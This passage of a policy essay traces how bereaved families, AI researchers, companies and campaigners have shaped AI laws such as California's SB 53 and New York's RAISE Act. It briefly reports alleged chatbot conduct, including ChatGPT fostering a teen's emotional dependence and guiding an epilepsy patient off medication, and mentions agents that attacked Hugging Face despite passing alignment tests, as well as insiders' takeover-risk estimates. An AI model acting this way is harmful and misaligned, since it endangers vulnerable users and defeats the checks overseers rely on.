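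The Raines' lawsuit had asked the court to order age checks, parental controls, warnings to parents and independent audits. All four appear in the law in some form, though campaign groups had wanted them too. The law's rule about memory matches the family's account more distinctively. Matthew Raine had told Congress that ChatGPT insisted it "knew Adam better than anyone else". CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that his family singled out the memory provision when they celebrated the new law.

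OpenAI publicly supported the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* recounts that in court the company has denied causing Adam's death and attributed it to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. These positions are compatible, since a company can accept a rule that also binds its competitors while refusing to pay damages. A company would have found it awkward to oppose a law that carried a dead boy's name, but OpenAI's support probably made the bill easier to sign, so the families can't take all the credit for the signing.

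They have achieved less in Washington. A month after the hearing, two senators introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors, but Congress apparently hadn't passed it by December 2026.

Garcia had sued both Character.AI and Google, and in January 2026 they agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents many of the families, announced three more suits against OpenAI. One concerns the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His parents want children's access to ChatGPT restricted until an independent party has verified that it is safe, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

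Later that month the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for her to come off her medication. Much as Nader had used Rubly's paper, their lawyers used one of OpenAI's technical documents, the Model Spec, a published rulebook for how its models should behave. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but that the guidance on medical advice carries less weight. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the limit that would have protected their daughter. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since withdrawn the model she used. No court had ruled on the allegations when City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter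 Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reported on the case.

### Being right about the harm and wrong about the cause

Garcia and the Raines know better than any engineer what they lost, and they don't need technical training to argue that a company shouldn't discuss suicide with a child for weeks without telling his parents. AIDS patients had similar authority to say which risks they were willing to take with their own lives. Practitioners have no special authority to answer these questions about harm, values and who should bear a risk.

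Outsiders have a much weaker claim when they say how something works or what caused an outcome. In the early 1990s, for example, the women's caucus of ACT UP in New York attacked ACTG 076, a planned trial of whether giving AZT to pregnant women kept their babies from catching HIV. The caucus called the trial unethical and "bad science", and said it put fetuses before women. Several African-American women who were helping to run the study denounced the critics. In 1994 the researchers stopped enrolling patients early because AZT had cut the share of infected babies from about 25% to about 8%. If the critics had blocked the trial, many more children would have caught the virus. The result for the babies doesn't answer the caucus's complaint that medicine neglected the women themselves, which may still have been fair.

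That campaign did little damage because it failed to stop the trial. A campaign by British parents in the 1970s did more damage, with doctors' help. In 1974 doctors at a London children's hospital described 36 children who had developed seizures and other neurological problems, and suggested that the whooping cough vaccine was responsible. Rosemary Fox led parents of disabled children in a campaign for compensation, and newspapers and television reported their stories. The share of children vaccinated against whooping cough fell from about 80% to about 30% within four years. Epidemics followed, with more than 100,000 cases in the late 1970s and dozens of deaths.

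The parents were right that their children were badly ill and that the trouble often began soon after an injection. But babies have several injections in their first year, which is also when some severe forms of epilepsy first appear. In 2006 the neurologist Samuel Berkovic and his colleagues tested 14 people whose brain damage had been blamed on vaccination, and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe epilepsy. A fever after the injection may have set off the first seizure, but these children would almost certainly have become ill anyway.

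Doctors share the blame with the parents, because doctors made the original mistake and a few prominent ones kept defending it. Fox was mainly asking for money, and in 1979 Parliament agreed to pay £10,000 to each severely damaged person. Her demand was reasonable however many victims there were, because a state that asks children to take a small risk for everyone's benefit should look after those who are harmed. The claim that the vaccine had caused the damage was disastrous because it frightened other parents away from a vaccine their children needed.

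The chatbot cases could contain the same mistake. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and some people who confide in it would die by suicide whatever it replied, so a growing number of lawsuits doesn't by itself show that chatbots cause deaths. The families do have better evidence than the British parents had, because a transcript shows what the chatbot wrote and not just that a death followed, but it can't show what the child would have done without the chatbot.

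California's rules also rest on guesses about cause and effect. Nobody has shown that two hours a day is the right limit, or that a chatbot with no memory is safer for a lonely 14-year-old than one that remembers he was in trouble yesterday. If the guesses are wrong, the harm will probably be far smaller than a whooping cough epidemic, though some teenagers may lose a conversation that was helping them. Researchers could test the guesses by comparing how often children reach a crisis before and after the new settings take effect, but they would need the companies' records.

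## Who is heard when AI law is made

Legislators and officials who write AI laws also choose whose advice to take. Some critics testify at hearings, as Adam Raine's father did in the Senate. Many more send a letter or written comment and never learn whether anyone read it. Several researchers have counted who takes part and what they say, and these counts are useful for checking the claims that companies and campaigners make about each other.

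### Six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on the oversight of AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants", but her own appendix lists 21 witnesses:

| Leach's category | Witnesses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei |
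| Technology industry and research or academia | 3 | Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 | William Saunders, Helen Toner |
| Academia, with no industry tie listed | 4 | Stuart Russell |
| Media industry | 3 | The chief executive of Condé Nast |
| Government | 1 | New Hampshire's secretary of state |

The eight people who spoke only for technology companies were 38% of the witnesses. Including everyone with a past or partial tie to the industry raises the share to 62%, close to Leach's figure. But that larger group includes Saunders, who signed the Right to Warn letter, and Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru before Google fired her in 2021. Both came to criticise the companies. Apart from the media executives, there were fewer people without technical practice. No bereaved parent testified at any of the six hearings,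 and parents did not get their Senate hearing until September 2025.

Leach argues that industry witnesses promoted three ideas that senators then repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies that build it are serving American values. In her best example, Altman said at the first hearing that OpenAI hoped to help cure cancer one day but that its systems couldn't do so yet. At the next hearing, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating Altman's caveat.

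Leach's other examples do badly on timing, the simplest of Dür's tests. She quotes Senator Cory Booker and William Dally of Nvidia, who both said that the genie was out of the bottle, but Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally testified at the third. She also quotes an executive who warned against Chinese-style regulation at the fifth hearing, but Senator Chris Coons had already brought up China's values at the first. The senators may have picked up these ideas from lobbyists earlier, or everyone may have got them from the same newspapers. Leach doesn't report how often each idea came up, so readers can't tell how typical her quotations are.

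The hearings also show that testifying doesn't guarantee influence. Bengio and Russell had both signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. At the hearing where they testified, Blumenthal said he didn't think a pause was going to happen, and compared AI to a gold rush. But in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to get a licence, as Altman had suggested at the first hearing. Congress never enacted the proposal.

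### Who brings evidence

When an American agency writes a rule, it usually has to publish a draft and consider comments from anyone who sends them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 comments from 40 federal files on AI, including both proposed rules and requests for information. They wanted to know whether companies swamp regulators with technical material that only companies can produce. They used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited, then compared comments of equal length:

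| Who wrote the comment | Sources cited, compared with a business |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. So companies were not overwhelming officials with research citations, at least in this case. About 56% of commenters cited their own organisation's work, but 38 commenters made over half of all such self-citations. Thirteen were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions.

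Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen the range of choices open to a decision-maker. That is too generous, because a campaigner can cite fifty papers that all support the same conclusion, and they didn't check what argument each citation supported. Self-citation isn't necessarily suspicious, since an organisation that has tested a model has good reason to cite the test.

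The sample also leaves out most of the people who wrote in. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, 8,327 of them from individuals. They also removed near-identical letters from campaigns. In one pair of these letters, an animator and the owner of a small animation company each complained that AI companies had used their work without consent or payment. A count of citations makes people like them look uninformed, even though they didn't need a source to know this.

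The study also doesn't show what officials did with any of this evidence, since many of the files haven't led to a rule. Tran and colleagues mention Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may cite a comment mainly to protect itself in court.

### Where companies have the advantage

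Companies have better ways to reach officials than a written comment. Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied them in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, holding 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. They count a policy as regulatory capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused it, so persuading a regulator to do something sensible doesn't qualify.

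Experts in 15 of the interviews mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and remedies people discuss. For example, a company can publish its own safety policy, which legislators then use as a starting point. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and industry's influence on academics came up in 10. A former congressional staffer said companies like to fight over technical details because they know them better, and compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

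Status came up in seven interviews. One expert said executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date and promote "the builders", who supposedly understand AI too well to fear it. This puts the argument that only practitioners can judge AI to commercial use. The argument persuades officials partly because the builders do know things that officials need.

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that companies would get weak rules or none, and most did not think American AI policy had been captured so far. David Sacks accused Anthropic of a different kind of capture, in which a company uses frightening rules to hurt its competitors. The interviews don't support that version, since that kind of motive came up in only three of the interviews. But Wei and colleagues didn't choose their experts at random, contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose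 AI, and did the interviews before most of the state bills.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach the much harsher conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to "ethics washing", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They had collected 25 of the articles themselves and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage in the months around three international AI summits. The most common argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

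These figures don't justify the alarm. Two researchers labelled each article, and before discussing their answers they agreed completely on only 21 articles and chose no mechanism in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles they collected themselves but 3% of those from Reuters, so the frequencies depend heavily on who picked the articles. Birhane and colleagues also count breaking copyright or privacy law as a mechanism of capture, even if no policy changed as a result. They acknowledge that their study is descriptive and can't show what caused any regulation. Their list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide to what to look for in a particular bill's history.

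### The bill that split the experts

Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. The bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth campaign group Encode.

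Practitioners disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who created the image collection that helped start the modern AI boom, wrote that it would hurt universities, small companies and people who share their models freely. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed it.

Each side pointed to the other's financial interests. Li had founded a startup with investment from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was fighting the bill. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had helped to found a company that sold AI security testing, and critics said he stood to profit from compulsory audits. He gave up his stake in July 2024. Legislators could not tell from these financial ties who was right about the technology, and a politician who wanted to follow the science could pick whichever scientists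 he liked, as Truman's advisers could in 1945.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill if Wiener made the changes it listed. In August Wiener dropped a planned state agency, removed the threat of perjury charges and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm happened. He said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's amendments. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

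Anthropic's influence on SB 1047 is the best documented in the bill's history. The company requested changes in writing, Wiener amended the text to match, and he explained why. Wiener badly needed a frontier developer that didn't oppose him, and Anthropic got the changes by offering to be one.

On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign the bill. Those still working at a company that opposed it were publicly contradicting their employer. Hollywood actors and directors sent their own letter. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

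Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", because it covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone was using them in risky settings. Opponents had made similar arguments. Ng wanted the state to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology, and Christina Montgomery of IBM had told senators the same at the first of Leach's hearings. But the idea was common, so the resemblance doesn't show whom Newsom had listened to. He was also under pressure from prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, and from an industry that pays a lot of tax in California.

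The campaigners won large majorities in both houses of the legislature but then lost to one person. The physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb had the same problem in 1950.

### From a report to a law

When Newsom announced the veto, he also named Li among the experts who would help him develop better rules. She led the resulting working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, and Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. About three weeks later, Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to include much of what they recommended, and Newsom signed it that September.

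| What the report recommended | What SB 53 contains |
|---|---|
| Make developers more open about their safety practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and all covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protection for some employees |
| Collect reports of incidents | Developers must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
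| Encourage outside evaluation, and protect researchers who do it | Large developers must say how far they used outside evaluators, but the law requires no audit and gives researchers no protection |
| Don't rely on computing power alone to decide which companies to cover, and keep the thresholds up to date | The strictest duties depend on both computing power and revenue, and a state agency must recommend updates each year |

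By Dür's tests, the working group's influence is very clear. The governor asked for the report, the bill changed within weeks of the report's publication, the two overlap in content, and lawmakers credited the group with "sound principles" in the law's opening section.

However, Newsom had chosen the group's leaders, one of whom was a leading opponent of the previous bill, so he probably had some idea of what they would say. Still, their final report warned that evidence of some severe risks, such as AI helping people make biological weapons, had grown in the few months since their draft.

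The bill follows the recommendations least closely on outside evaluation, the one that would have made it easiest to check what companies say about themselves. Wiener's July draft required independent audits from 2030, but the requirement was removed before the final vote. Industry groups' objections to the bill's burdens are a plausible explanation, though it isn't clear whose objection led to the removal.

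Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements. It got part of what it asked for, since California may accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents. SB 53 also dropped the most contested parts of SB 1047, including the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. So the companies that had fought SB 1047 got a much lighter law, and their opposition in 2024 may have affected SB 53 more than anything they said about the new bill.

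Encode also sponsored the new bill, SB 53. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to the home of its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena from OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. The subpoena covered, among other things, Calvin's private messages about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was funding its critics. Calvin said Musk wasn't funding Encode and called the subpoena intimidation. A subpoena is lawful, unlike some of what General Motors did to Ralph Nader, but it will still make an organisation with a handful of staff hesitate to sponsor another bill.

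### An engineer in the legislature

A practitioner can become a legislator instead of advising one. Alex Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked for the data company Palantir until 2019. He later won a seat in the New York State Assembly, where he sponsored the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion of damage, with fines of up to $30 million.

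Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign the bill for six months. Technology trade groups called it unworkable, and in December reporters learned that Hochul had proposed replacing most of it with the language of SB 53. More than 150 parents, some of whom had lost children, asked her to sign it unchanged. She signed it on 19 December, after Bores and his co-sponsor agreed to amendments that removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

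The parents therefore did not get what they had asked for. Bores kept some provisions that California's law doesn't have, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and a new office to oversee developers. Much of the rest follows SB 53, so the experts Newsom chose in California may have affected New York's law more than most people who lobbied in Albany did. The New York law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

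By then Bores was running for Congress. In November 2025 he became the first target of Leading the Future, a political fund that had launched with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others. Some of its ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which sold software to the immigration authorities and was co-founded by Joe Lonsdale, one of the fund's backers. Bores says he left Palantir over its work for those authorities.

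On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. One of its leaders, Brad Carson, later wrote about the power of warnings from insiders. He is an outside commentator, but readers might want to know that Anthropic had funded his group.

The campaign against Bores began too late to affect the vote on RAISE, though Hochul had not yet signed the bill. Its backers presumably also wanted other legislators to notice. Comparing how many legislators sponsored strict AI bills before and after November 2025, particularly in competitive seats, would test whether that worked better than an election result would, because voters have many reasons to choose a candidate. Nobody seems to have made that comparison.

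### Three former insiders in New York

On 5 October 2026, all 51 members of New York's city council met as a single committee for the first time since 2022. They were considering a package of AI bills from the speaker, Julie Menin. Gioino reports that Jacob Coxon came voluntarily, while the council used its rarely used subpoena power to call Daniel Kokotajlo and Turner. A subpoena may suit a willing witness, since it is harder for an employer to punish someone for answering a lawful demand.

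Coxon said it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Both are personal guesses, like Evan Hubinger's, and the council could make little use of them.

The witnesses were more useful when they described how the companies work. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies, and that people "do not check it that carefully anymore". He had left Anthropic less than a month earlier, so he could have seen this himself. Kokotajlo pointed out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had scored reasonably well on alignment tests. That is an important fact about the tests, but he had left OpenAI in 2024 and was relying on what the company had since disclosed, as any careful outsider could have done.

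OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also appeared before the council, and none of them could say how big the risk was. They were probably being honest, but the council did hear numbers from people who, unlike the companies, had no current access to the models, and a member could easily have mistaken their confidence for knowledge.

None of Menin's bills is known to have become law by early December. She had proposed them before the hearing, so the three witnesses' testimony could at most have changed the details or won votes. A city also has little power over how a company in San Francisco trains a model. The hearing put Turner's account of Google's Pentagon contract on the public record, which may be more useful than any effect it had on the bills.

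### An accord without a penalty

In late September, the week before the New York hearing, six chief executives signed an agreement with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press, they were Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The agreement is voluntary and leaves room for later regulation, but it consists mostly of promises, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

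Companies had the most obvious influence on the accord, since their chief executives had to agree to it. Critics had wanted outside auditors for years, so independent practitioners and campaigners can claim some credit for the idea. But Anthropic and OpenAI had promised earlier that month to let evaluators work inside their companies, so the accord added little to those two companies' commitments, though it may have been a real step for the others.

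Whether this counts as capture in Wei and colleagues' sense depends on what would have happened without the accord. If it took the place of a law, the companies got the weak rules that most of the interviewed experts feared. But Congress wasn't close to passing a law in September, and Trump had been dismissing calls for regulation. Critics can also use a voluntary promise later, by publicly asking a company why it hasn't kept it.

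### Amodei's five rules

Two months later one of the signatories argued that promises like these weren't enough. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay on pacing AI, this time with an outline for legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he welcomed the White House accord but warned that a single company could endanger the public by going back on its commitments. He proposed five rules:

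- Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test the most advanced models, and the government could block an unsafe one.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access that employees have.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones.
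- Companies could not go past certain levels of capability unless their safeguards had improved to match.

He wanted these to be a federal minimum that states could exceed, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm they caused even if they had followed every rule. He also backed three bills to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Anthropic already does, to some extent, what the first and third rules would require. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may support regulation partly because they already do what it would require. Anthropic is asking for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days but plans to try only 14 itself. Amodei would probably reply that a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, which is his argument for a law. The Business Times reports that he called Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model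 "very substantial", given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Other parts of the outline are hard to explain as self-interest because they would burden Anthropic. A company trying to capture its regulators wouldn't normally ask to remain liable even when it obeys the law, or invite all fifty states to go further. However, the first version of the bill that Anthropic circulated privately would have taken several powers away from the states. Wei and colleagues had noted that many companies support regulation in public but support it much less in private. Anyone judging Anthropic's position should therefore compare the essay with the next bill text its lobbyists bring to Congress.

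Dario Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) in the conservative *National Review*. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), in the left-leaning Common Dreams, reports safety experts' objection that the rules wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances, though it also says the proposals were more detailed than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. Greg Casar, the congressman who had questioned OpenAI about its whistleblowers, responded that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better. He and Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

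Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published their own, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". The strikingly similar wording doesn't show that either side influenced the other, since people have worried about losing control of machines for as long as AI has been a field. But the essay does give campaigners a new kind of authority to cite. Russell, who had given a similar warning for years on his own authority, told Associated Press that the companies themselves were saying human life might well end if they succeeded.

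### The new Congress

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that federal AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, who hand both houses of Congress to the Democrats in January. Stanton adds that voters in the midterm elections signalled they were "unhappy about AI". In an AP-NORC poll that September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

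The leading proposals for AI legislation include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let a company stop its own systems. Some have support from both parties. Practitioners had worked on most of these ideas for years before senators took them up, and California's SB 53 already requires incident reports. If one of these ideas became federal law, it would be hard to show that any single critic was responsible.

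Two disagreements could still stop a bill from passing. Members of Congress haven't agreed on whether federal rules should override state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE. Trump has also resisted anything that might slow the industry, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of both houses required to override a veto. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats fit their proposals to the framework the White House published in March, which asks Congress to protect children and keep electricity prices down, among other things. He doubted that they could do this and also convince voters that a bill addressed all their concerns. A law based on that framework might help the families who sued chatbot companies more than the researchers who fear losing control of AI.

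Outside campaigners want much more. In the first week of December, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development. The group modelled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. Nat Purser, whose research institute wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, said she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier because of the public's growing interest and the number of states that had begun passing their own laws. If she is right about the states, the people who got SB 53 and RAISE through their legislatures have also had some influence in Washington.

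The export controls that Amodei and OpenAI support could pass sooner, because members of Congress were trying to add them to a defence bill due before the end of 2026. Without any planning by practitioners or campaigners, the controls gained momentum from a scandal over Huang's personal life that raised doubts about whether Nvidia was following the existing rules.

From January, Democratic committee chairs will also decide who testifies. Democrats also ran the six hearings that Leach studied, which included 15 hours of testimony but did not lead to a law.
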